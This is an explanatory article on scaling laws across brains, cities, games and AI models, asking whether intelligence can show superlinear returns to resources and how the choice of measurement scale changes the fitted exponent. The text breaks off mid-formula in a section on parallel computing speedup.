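# Scaling laws in cognition and whether intelligence can show superlinear returns to resources

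## What superlinear returns to intelligence would mean

A scaling law relates how much a system achieves to how much of some resource it has. The system may be an animal brain, a person, a research team or an AI model, and the resource may be neurons, computing power, training data, hours of thought or the number of minds at work. Returns are superlinear if doubling the resource more than doubles the achievement, linear if it exactly doubles it, and sublinear if it less than doubles it. Neuroscientists, psychologists, urban researchers and AI researchers have all fitted laws of this kind, though mostly not to find out whether intelligence can show superlinear returns. That question comes from the debate about the future of AI. If it can, a machine as capable as a person might need only a little more hardware to become far more capable.

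### The exponent

Most of the laws in question are power laws. They relate output *Y* to a resource *R* by

*Y* = *c* × *R*^β

where the constant *c* depends on the units and β is the scaling exponent. Multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor (2^β for a doubling), wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log *Y* = log *c* + β log *R*, which is a straight line of slope β on doubly logarithmic axes. For small changes, β is therefore the percentage rise in output for a one per cent rise in the resource.

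| Exponent β | Output after doubling the resource | Output after a thousandfold increase | Increase in the resource that doubles output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | ×2.22 | ×2,800 | ×1.83 |
| 1 | ×2 | ×1,000 | ×2 |
| 0.75 | ×1.68 | ×178 | ×2.52 |
| 0.05 | ×1.035 | ×1.41 | about ×1,000,000 |
| logarithm | a fixed addition | about ten such additions | depends on the starting point |

The value 1.15 comes from research on cities by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), who reported in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* that most measures of wealth, innovation and crime scale with population with exponents close to it. They describe this as a 15 per cent gain per head with every doubling of a city's size, but the exponent implies 11 per cent, since 2^0.15 is 1.11. The 15 per cent figure matches an approximation that *Socio-economic urban scaling properties*, a study of Brazilian cities, derives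 from the power law: the fractional change in output per head is roughly (β − 1) times the fractional change in population. This approximation works for changes of a few per cent but is too high for a doubling.

Biologists have long used an exponent of about 0.75 to relate the energy an animal burns to its body mass, so a large animal needs less energy per kilogram than a small one. In AI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and recorded their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss fell in proportion to computing power raised to −0.050, so the reciprocal of the loss, one possible index of performance, rises with an exponent of 0.05. Under this law, doubling computing power cuts the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes twenty doublings. Many formulas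 also include a floor that the loss cannot fall below, however much of the resource is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives loss as *L*∞ + *AC*^−α, where *C* is the resource and *L*∞ is the floor. Only the loss above the floor follows a power law.

Logarithmic returns are an extreme case of sublinear returns. Each doubling of the resource adds a fixed amount to output, whereas under a power law it multiplies output by a fixed factor. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes logarithmic returns as a cost of inputs that rises exponentially with the quality of the output. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes such a rule for AI. Its rough estimate is 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing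 power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), though it allows for anything from 25 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, or about 15 per doubling, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take eighteen tenfold increases. No single exponent fits a logarithmic curve, because its slope on doubly logarithmic axes falls towards zero as output keeps rising.

### Marginal returns and growth over time

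Total returns are everything that a given quantity of the resource yields, and marginal returns are what one more unit would add. Under a power law the marginal return is β*cR*^(β−1), which rises with the resource when β is above one and falls when β is below one. The total can still grow large while marginal returns fall. At β = 0.75, sixteen times the resource gives eight times the output, although one more unit adds only half as much as it did at the start. Under a logarithm the marginal return shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*R*, but the total still has no ceiling. A ceiling requires a steeper decline. For example, if each unit adds half as much as the one before it, the total never reaches twice the first contribution.

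Outside pure power laws, an exponent above one does not necessarily mean rising marginal returns. Suppose the first 50 units of some resource achieve nothing and every later unit adds one unit of output. Going from 100 units to 200 then triples the output, from 50 to 150, while the marginal return stays constant over that range. A power law fitted to only those two points would have an exponent of about 1.58.

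Superlinear returns are also easy to confuse with exponential growth. The exponent β describes how output changes with a resource, whereas exponential growth describes how output changes over time. In a bacterial culture with plenty of food, twice as many bacteria produce twice as many offspring, so the returns to bacteria are linear, but the culture grows exponentially because the offspring also reproduce. Even sublinear returns can accompany exponential growth. If computing power doubled every year, an index of performance with β = 0.05 would grow by 3.5 per cent a year.

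Graham (2023), an essayist and startup investor, conflates exponential growth with superlinear returns in a popular essay that names the first as a basic cause of the second and gives bacterial cultures as an example. Graham reasons that if the growth rate were proportional to performance *p*, the reward after time *t* would be proportional to *p*^*t*. For a fixed period, this is indeed a power law in performance, with *t* as its exponent. But the exponent depends on how long the compounding has run, so it is not evidence that more of any resource makes a mind disproportionately better.

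### Three relations under one name

The phrase "returns to intelligence" covers at least three relations. Resources yield cognitive performance, as when more computing power improves a program's predictions. Performance yields results in the world, such as discoveries, profits or surviving offspring. Results can then yield more resources, as when a firm spends its profits on computers or a research group finds a cheaper way to make chips. Each relation has its own curve, and evidence about the shape of one curve does not apply to the others.

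AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* describes a hypothetical case in which each doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points, which is a logarithmic return. Twenty points above the smartest living person might still be enough to succeed in areas of science where thousands of scientists have failed. To extend the example, suppose that every twenty points multiplies scientific results by a factor *m*. Results then follow a power law in hardware with exponent log₂ *m*. The exponent is 2 if *m* = 4 and 0.58 if *m* = 1.5, so the same hardware and the same gains in IQ are consistent with either superlinear or sublinear returns in science. When both relations are power laws, their exponents multiply, so if performance grows as the square root of the resource and results grow as the cube of performance, the overall exponent is 1.5.

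A large gain in cognition can also bring a small payoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) separates the cognitive return on a larger brain from the reproductive return on better cognition, and notes that John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest person of his time, had one child. Thresholds can also turn a small difference in performance into a large difference in reward. In Graham's example, a runner a few per cent faster than the rest wins every race, however much or little training the extra speed took. In the comments on the logarithmic proposal for AI, one reader observed that returns to intelligence among humans vary by task from sublinear to exponential, and that some tasks are impossible below a certain level of intelligence. The post's author agreed that economic returns were hard to estimate, and expected the first minds to reach a new level of difficulty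 to find many easy gains there that later ones would not.

A claim about returns to intelligence must specify the resource as carefully as the output. Kaplan and colleagues found that the same measure of loss had an exponent of 0.076 against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.095 against the quantity of data and 0.050 against computing power. Each figure assumes that nothing else is in short supply. A model eight times as large needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty, and enlarging only the model or only the dataset brought diminishing returns. Counting neurons in a brain raises the same difficulty, since a larger brain may also be organised differently.

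Time and the number of minds are harder to compare, because computing power can increase either. It can run one mind faster, run a larger mind, or run more copies. Yudkowsky ranks extra copies lowest, then size and speed, with better design at the top. Part of the reasoning, taken from computer science, is that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse is not always possible. Yudkowsky admits to "considerable handwaving" about size. If β for the size of a mind is 0.75, a mind twice the size does 1.68 times the work, so two ordinary minds do better if the work divides cleanly between them. If β is above one, the single large mind does more work than the two ordinary ones.

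### Why forecasters care

The statistician I. J. Good was early to consider returns to size in AI. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that engineers who had built a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence could probably match a baby's by spending many times as much, and that spending only slightly more again would produce a baby Newton or better. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. In a footnote, Good considered whether a brain beyond a certain number of neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, but he thought other explanations, such as practical limits on head size, better accounted for why people are not much cleverer.

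The better-known version appeared three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the money would make it ultraintelligent. That guess implies that performance rises steeply with resources. The explosion also requires that better machines keep producing better machines, and Good did not specify a curve for either relationship.

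In 2013, Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He compares these returns to a number from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. If the number is below one, the chain reaction dies out, which corresponds to an "intelligence fizzle" in AI. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth like an expanding economy, and if it is well above one, there is an explosion. The fizzle scenario depends on logarithmic returns. If 1,000 units of cognitive work yield a gain of log 1,000, or 6.908 with natural logarithms, then adding that gain to the original work and trying again yields 6.915, and the next round gives the same result to three decimal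 places. Yudkowsky considers an explosion more likely, partly because of how human brains evolved, but expects no single law to cover every kind of cognitive investment.

The exponent affects when machines would reach superhuman performance, even if no machine ever redesigns itself. AI Impacts points out that with superlinear returns to hardware, when a machine of human ability costs as much as a human, a machine at twice the price does more than twice the work. Developers might also reach human ability on hardware that costs much less than a human. They could then scale it up at once, and the interval between human and superhuman performance would be short. With a low exponent, the same increase in spending would buy little extra ability, at least from a single larger system.

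Many people start from the opposite intuition. In a 2022 LessWrong question, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy?*, a reader was baffled that others expected returns on cognitive investment to hold up beyond the human level. The questioner expected marginal returns to diminish "at a superlinear rate". Here "superlinear" describes how fast returns shrink, so the phrase means nearly the opposite of superlinear returns. One argument concerned predictive accuracy. Moving from 50 to 75 to 87.5 per cent halves the error each time, but each halving adds only half as many correct predictions as the last. The questioner conceded that the pattern reverses at lower levels, where accuracy doubles with each step from 6.25 to 12.5 to 25 to 50 per cent. Another argument was that natural selection would have kept raising human intelligence until further increases brought no net benefit.

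Much of the dispute in the replies is over what to count. One respondent measured accuracy by how long a chain of reasoning can be while staying mostly free of error. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent allows a chain ten times as long, so returns don't diminish on that measure. Another respondent thought the matter trivial, since two robots are twice as smart as one. The questioner answered that Garry Kasparov had beaten a whole team at chess. The respondent then granted that two robots supply twice as many thoughts of the same quality, which is "a completely different question" from building one robot with twice the IQ. When someone else supposed that AI might level off at ten times average human intelligence, the reply was that intelligence has no natural units for measuring such a multiple.

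## How the choice of measuring scale decides the exponent

An exponent compares the percentage change in output with the percentage change in a resource. Researchers can count resources such as neurons, people and computing operations, but a percentage change in intelligence has no definite meaning until they choose a rule for turning performance into numbers. Different rules give different exponents for the same minds.

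### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale records only order. If three programs score 1, 2 and 3, any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 4 and 9, would serve as well. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary.

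Only a ratio scale gives a power law a fixed exponent. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every output by the same number, which changes the constant *c* in the power law but not the exponent β. An interval scale also allows adding a constant to every output, which bends the straight line on doubly logarithmic axes, so the exponent varies along the curve. An interval scale still shows whether equal additions of the resource bring growing or shrinking gains. An ordinal scale doesn't, because it allows any change that keeps the scores in the same order. Squaring every score doubles the exponent, so an output that grew as *R*^0.6 grows as *R*^1.2, and sublinear returns become superlinear. Taking logarithms turns any power law into logarithmic returns, and exponentiating turns it back.

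The problem arises even for quantities that researchers measure precisely. Kaplan and colleagues found that the reciprocal of a language model's pretraining loss grows as computing power raised to the exponent 0.050. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty. When the loss halves from 3 to 1.5, perplexity falls from 20 to 4.5. At a loss of 3, the reciprocal of perplexity has an exponent of 0.15, three times the figure for loss.

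### Playing strength and Elo ratings

Games are an easier case because the odds of winning provide a measure of strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, every player has a strength *P*, and the chance that A beats B is *P*_A/(*P*_A + *P*_B). Strength is a ratio scale, since a player with zero strength always loses and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. The Elo rating, used in chess, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of *P*, plus an arbitrary constant. Multiplying strength by ten therefore adds 400 Elo points, and doubling it adds about 120. Elo is an interval scale, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000.

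Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how playing strength grows with resources in AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. They trained networks of many sizes, six times each, on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. They then rated the agents' strength from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. When compute was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When they used the best network size for each amount of training compute, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. These trends held until the agents came close to perfect play.

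An exponent of 0.88 has these consequences in Connect Four:

| Parameters | Strength *P* | Elo rating | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | +0 | 50% |
| ×2 | ×1.84 | +106 | 65% |
| ×10 | ×7.6 | +352 | 88% |
| ×100 | ×58 | +704 | 98% |

All the columns describe the same games. Strength is nearly proportional to size, and the expected score flattens out below 100 per cent. Elo rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size, so a reader who saw only that column would report logarithmic returns.

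Neumann and Gros point out that researchers sometimes missed power laws in games because they plotted Elo. In 2021, for example, Jones reported that AlphaZero agents playing the board game Hex gained Elo in proportion to the logarithm of compute. When Elo is converted to strength, strength grows as compute to the power of about 1.3 in the same data, which is superlinear. Neumann and Gros could not explain why this exponent is so far above their own 0.55, but they suggest that the cause may be the game or Jones's networks, which grew in depth as well as width.

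The exponent also depends on which resource is measured. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, rounds the exponent for model size to one, so two otherwise identical models split the wins in proportion to their parameter counts. Gros adds that training compute grows as the square of model size. For the same agents, strength therefore grows linearly with parameters but sublinearly with compute, as its square root.

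Even winning odds are a natural unit only for a particular contest. If the Connect Four agents played best-of-three matches with no draws, luck would matter less, and for closely matched players the exponent would be multiplied by about 1.5. It would rise from 0.88 to 1.32, making returns to size superlinear even though the agents had not changed. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that the Connect Four exponent also changed with the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each move.

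The follow-up also found that in Checkers and Oware, strength rose with network size and then fell for the largest networks. No change of scale could remove this fall, since squaring the strengths or taking their logarithms would still leave the largest networks below smaller ones. Neumann and Gros link the fall to the unusual frequency of late-game positions in these games, which larger networks learned at the expense of more important early positions.

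### Item response theory, IQ and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, a method for designing and scoring tests, puts a question in place of the opponent. In its simplest version, a person of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*d*−*a*)), which is the Elo formula in different units. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*, about 2.7, on every question, so ability is the logarithm of a strength. Many versions add a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong and weak candidates more sharply than others.

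Traditional IQ tests space their scores differently. Testers rank a large sample of people and assign numbers so that the ranks fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers chose that curve. Since the scores are based on ranks, someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50 per cent more intelligent than average. According to the LessWrong post that proposed logarithmic returns to compute, these IQ scores line up with item-response scores between about 70 and 145. If so, each IQ point within that range multiplies the odds of answering correctly by a roughly constant factor, and IQ is a logarithmic scale in the same sense as Elo.

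The research group Epoch AI applies item response theory to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They treat each benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, as one large question, and predict a model's score as

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α the benchmark's slope and σ the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same one. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

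The scores do not determine a zero or a unit for capability. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. In those units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 2.65, or 46 per cent more. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, or 15 per cent more. An exponent depends on such percentages, so nobody can read one off the index. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores.

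A steady rise on the index can correspond to exponential growth in another measure. Ho and colleagues found that each unit of capability on their scale goes with a roughly fortyfold increase in time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task an AI can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. A different mix of benchmarks would change how the models compare. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by a team that evaluates AI systems, proposes defining a set of basic capabilities in advance instead of inferring them from existing benchmarks, but each capability would still need its own scale.

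### Proportional to compute, or to its logarithm

In a 2022 essay, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed that the capability of the best brains and artificial networks is proportional to their net training compute, meaning operations per step multiplied by the number of steps over training or upbringing. Cannell put this compute at about 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for the language model GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. The rule implies β = 1. The 2026 LessWrong post's figure of about 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute seems to contradict it directly.

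Much of this contradiction disappears with a change of units, because the LessWrong scale is 50 times the base-10 logarithm of Cannell's capability, plus a constant. A human has 10^8 times the training compute of a bee, which makes the human 100 million times as capable by Cannell's rule and 400 IQ points ahead by the logarithmic one, assuming IQ can be applied to bees. Cannell's evidence cannot show which scale is right, because it is only a ranking of worms below bees, bees below ravens and ravens below people, and compute, its square and its logarithm all produce that ranking. Cannell's forecast of a 75 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032 depends on when training runs will match the human brain's estimated total compute, so it does not require capability to be proportional to compute.

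The LessWrong author accepts that any two measures are equally valid if one always rises with the other, but defends the logarithm as the simpler description. Success on a typical benchmark follows a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and most benchmarks go from hard to nearly solved as effective compute grows by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. The curves would be lopsided if plotted against compute itself, and their widths would grow with the amount of compute. A reader reasonably objected that test designers create this pattern, since they release no benchmark that models have already mastered and set the difficulty so that scores do not reach the top too soon. Even if the designers had no influence on the curves, their symmetry would only be a reason to use the logarithm in graphs, and would not show that equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal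 steps in intelligence.

The post also claims that IQ maps linearly onto Elo ratings for any conflict in which intelligence matters, and that the side with a 100-point IQ lead wins very reliably. At 50 points per tenfold increase, a 100-point lead takes 100 times the compute. If that side wins at odds of 100 to 1, strength in conflict is proportional to compute, which matches Cannell's rule. At odds of 1,000 to 1 the exponent would be 1.5, and at 10 to 1 it would be 0.5.

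Some of the disagreement is real. Cannell counts raw operations, so a new algorithm that improves a model without extra operations raises effective compute but not Cannell's measure. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of systems differently, and testing the systems would show which ranking is right.

The figure of 50 points is also a factual claim, and differences between people fit it poorly. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), a blog post, notes that people's brains differ by less than a factor of two in their number of neurons. At that rate, doubling effective compute should add about 15 IQ points. Yet people with IQs of 70 and 130 are 60 points apart, which would require a sixteenfold difference in effective compute, or fourfold at 100 points per tenfold increase, the top of the post's range. Cannell's rule has the same problem, because two adults of the same age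 with similar brains have had about the same training compute and can still differ widely in ability. Measuring ability on a different scale would not explain why people with such similar inputs differ so much.

The LessWrong author recognises the problem. The gap might come from more efficient algorithms in some brains, better learning, genetic differences, or variation in the small share of neurons that handle abstract thought. Any of these could make effective compute vary much more than brain size. But nobody can measure a brain's effective compute except through its performance, so the rule is hard to test in people.

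### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) compares two popular graphs of AI progress. The Epoch index climbs in a fairly straight line, while time horizons curve upwards exponentially. Lewis argues that the graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that nobody knows which axis is right. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down require an interval scale of capability, and claims that one system is ten times better than another require a ratio scale. Lewis thinks no existing measure provides either.

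The argument separates two inferences, one from a score to the trait that the test measures and one from that trait to the ability people care about. Each can preserve the order of people while distorting the distances between them. Running speed has a ratio scale, and fast runners tend to be better footballers, but doubling a player's speed would not double their footballing ability. Bradley–Terry strength works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. One could also calculate a strength for answering mathematics questions, but it would not measure mathematical ability itself.

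In the Epoch index, a logistic curve sets the distances between models. On a benchmark of standard slope, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models.

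A more serious problem is that benchmark designers respond to the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newer "reasoning" models excel. Lewis suspects that this shift explains part of the index's acceleration in 2024. We can statistically separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only if we assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, we can only rank the models. Stricter assumptions and questions chosen to have equal slopes could give a true interval scale, but it would measure the tendency to answer those questions correctly.

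Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes a similar argument about individual benchmarks. The original version of FrontierMath had 300 difficult mathematics problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That gain could come from a broad advance in mathematics or from one new skill that 60 similar problems happen to require. Lizka doubts that combining many benchmarks removes such distortions, because the same pressures shape them all. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only three independent pieces of evidence.

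This argument still allows some scales to be better than others. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all previous progress in AI combined. Few people would accept that, which counts against using time horizon to represent what they mean by "capability", but not against using it for other purposes. People can also compare some gaps without a unit. For example, most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland.

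Lewis also considers the history of temperature measurement. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so early thermometers disagreed about intervals until better instruments and a theory of heat provided a scale that did not depend on the liquid. Something similar may happen for intelligence, but no theory yet determines which scale to use.

### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling does not change rankings or thresholds, such as the amount of compute at which a program first beats the best human player. When a conclusion depends on more than order, researchers can at least repeat the analysis on several scales. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, did this with the Epoch index, the Arena Elo rating and an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Two of its results kept the same sign on all three, but sizes had to be converted between scales.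 A cut-off of 12 points on the Epoch index became 94.7 on Arena Elo and 5.0 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Rates of exchange between resources survive as well. Suppose a laboratory's performance is *f*(*C*, *L*), where *C* is computing power and *L* the number of researchers. The number of researchers that one extra unit of computing power can replace, while performance stays the same, is

(∂*f*/∂*C*) / (∂*f*/∂*L*)

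Measuring performance on another scale, *g*(*f*), where *g* is a smooth increasing function, multiplies both derivatives by the same factor *g*′, which cancels. Neumann and Gros found such a rate for their game-playing agents. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62 in Connect Four and 0.63 in Pentago, close to the ratio of the separate exponents (0.55/0.88 = 0.625). Squaring the strengths would double both exponents and leave their ratio unchanged.

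Effective compute is also an exchange rate between innovation and scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from researchers at Epoch, the increase in scale that would match a given performance without the innovation. An algorithm that reaches the old performance with a tenth of the computing power multiplies effective compute by ten at that level, whether one measures performance in Elo, IQ or percentage correct. The factor may be larger or smaller at another level. Lizka similarly suggests using benchmarks to estimate how many months one group of models is behind another, or how fast the cost of a given score is falling, because these estimates don't depend on the benchmarks' doubtful units.

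Rates of exchange cannot show whether returns are superlinear, though. Doubling both computing power (*C*) and research staff (*L*) doubles performance if it equals √(*CL*) and quadruples it if it equals *CL*, but both formulas give the same rate of exchange between computers and researchers. Choosing between them requires an output with a natural unit, such as patents, hours of work or money. The exponent of about 1.15 that Bettencourt and colleagues reported for cities is based on quantities of this kind, including patent counts, which there is no reason to square before fitting the curve.

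For AI, Lizka recommends measuring the profits that AI agents earn and how much faster people work with AI than without it. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option but warns that revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a product and how firms compete. Patent counts are also flawed, because a patent for a new class of drugs counts the same as one for a slightly better bottle cap. If a laboratory doubled its staff and obtained 2.2 times as many patents but only 1.8 times the revenue, its returns would be superlinear in patents and sublinear in revenue, and both exponents would be correct.

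## Why a superlinear exponent needs a mechanism of its own

The laboratory in the example above obtains 2.2 times as many patents when it doubles its staff. Two copies of the old laboratory working separately would obtain only twice as many, so the extra 10 per cent must come from something else, such as better equipment, a more lenient patent office, or conversations between old and new staff.

Writers on computing, robotics, cities and biological growth have each made part of an argument for treating exponents above one with suspicion. In general form it has four steps:

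1. Independent units doing separable work add up linearly.
2. Shared costs, duplicated work and the exhaustion of easy problems push the exponent below one.
3. An exponent above one therefore shows that something besides the number of units changes with size.
4. Until someone identifies that something and tests it apart from the fitted curve, nobody can safely extrapolate the exponent.

When workers are independent, their total output grows linearly with their number, almost by definition. A hundred clerks who each work through their own pile of forms and need nothing from one another process a hundred times as many forms as one clerk. Real groups often do worse, because people queue for the same equipment and make the same discoveries twice. Yudkowsky suspects that in many sciences exponentially growing investment yields roughly constant progress each year, because social factors dilute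 the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. He also mentions a less cynical explanation, that the easier discoveries came first.

But sharing can also raise the exponent, because a shared fixed cost acts like the unproductive first units described earlier. If a laboratory with budget *B* must first buy a microscope at cost *F*, and every further pound buys the same amount of research, the exponent is *B*/(*B* − *F*). It is 2 when the budget is 2*F* and 1.1 when the budget is 11*F*. The second step of the argument is therefore a tendency with exceptions. The example also supports the fourth step. An exponent of 2 fitted to small laboratories would give badly wrong predictions for large ones, but someone who knew about the microscope would expect the exponent to fall towards 1 as budgets grow.

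*Universal growth scaling law determined by dimensionality* (Zhao, 2022) makes a similar argument about growth in nature. In Zhao's model, producers pass a resource to consumers, as prey do to predators, and neither the individuals nor the speed of flow changes as the system grows. The resource takes longer to cross a larger system, so proportionally more of it is in transit. The mass of consumers therefore grows only as the 2/3 power of the resource in two dimensions and the 3/4 power in three. To get an exponent above one, Zhao has to drop the fixed speed. If transit time falls as *M*^−*y*, where *M* is the amount of resource, the exponent becomes 1 + *y*. Zhao suggests just-in-time manufacturing in big cities as an example. But *y* can be any positive number, so the model can fit any exponent above one, and it doesn't explain a particular value until someone measures transit times.

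### One processor imitating many

Parallel computing is the clearest case, because engineers can run the same job on different numbers of processors. They define the speedup on *p* processors as *T*₁/*T*ₚ, the time the job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on *p*. If the speedup followed a power law, *p*^β, an exponent above one would mean a speedup greater than *p*.

*A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) gives the standard reason for thinking superlinear speedup impossible. With *p* processors, at least one must do a *p*-th of the work or more, so *T*ₚ is at least *T*₁/*p* and the speedup is at most *p*. If sharing the job seems to reduce the total work, one processor can get the same reduction by imitating many. Suppose ten processors finish a job in one hour and the usual single-processor program takes fifteen. One processor could do the first step of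 each of the ten, then the second step of each, and so on, and finish in ten hours. The fifteen-hour program was therefore not the best one for a single processor, and against the better program the speedup is only ten. *Going Superlinear*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gives this argument as an objection a reader might raise, namely that anyone who finds a superlinear speedup has really found an inefficiency in the sequential algorithm, the version that runs on one processor.

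Köppeler, Pacut and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, built a system with a very large superlinear speedup that fits this argument. They divided requests for *m* items among *k* workers, so each worker handled *m*/*k* items. Each worker kept a list and moved an item to the front when it was requested. A worker's own items soon filled the front of its list, and the longest search fell from *m* items to *m*/*k*. Each of the *k* workers was then *k* times as fast, so the speedup was *k*². In simulations with 100,000 items, 48 processor cores reached a speedup of about 3,300, which is more than 48² = 2,304.

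Köppeler and colleagues also ran all the workers on a single core. The speedup still grew in proportion to the number of workers, so one core ran faster by simulating many. Half of the exponent of 2 came from extra processors and the other half from a better way of organising the list. With one worker for every item, the arrangement amounts to a hash table, a standard method of finding items directly, which a single processor could have used from the start.

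A large speedup can also come from a slow baseline. The same team rewrote the part of Linux that checks network traffic against firewall rules. With one realistic set of rules, their version ran 52 times as fast on 32 cores as on one, yet it handled less traffic than the ordinary version on the same 32 cores.

### Exceptions to the imitation argument

In *Superlinear Speedup in HPC Systems*, Ristov, Prodan and colleagues (2016) sort the observed cases by cause. Some depend on luck. Suppose ten processors each search a tenth of a database, and all stop when one of them finds the target. If the target is at the start of the eighth tenth, they find it immediately, while a single processor reading from the beginning must first search seven tenths of the data. If the target is at the start of the first tenth, the extra processors save no time. Averaged over random target positions, ten processors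 cut the search time tenfold, so the returns are linear.

Memory provides a more substantial exception. A processor keeps the data it is using in a cache, a small memory much faster than the main one. Ten processors usually bring ten caches, and data too large for one cache may fit into ten. A single processor cannot reproduce this because it has only one cache. The advantage exists only for a range of problem sizes, since small problems fit into one cache and very large ones overflow all ten. It also varies with the hardware. Ristov and colleagues describe a matrix calculation with a superlinear speedup on an AMD chip but not on an Intel one. They think the AMD chip gained more because its main memory was slower relative to its cache.

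In *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, Hamann and Reina (2021) trace much of the disagreement to what people count as a unit. A "pure" unit adds one thing, such as processing power, while a "combined" unit also adds memory or other resources. They hold that superlinear speedup is possible with combined units but not with pure ones. Their robotic example is three robots that join together to cross a gap too wide for one robot to cross in any amount of time. Each robot is a combined unit because it adds both pulling power and length.

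These are real superlinear returns, even counting all the added resources. Doubling both the processors and the memory can more than double the speed. The gain comes from crossing a threshold, where the data fit into the cache or the team spans the gap, and it ends soon afterward. Hamann and Reina point out that if the gap widened along with the team, no team would cross it.

### Gunther's law

Engineers describe how speedup usually falls short of linear with a formula from Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance. On *N* processors the speedup is

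*S*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1))

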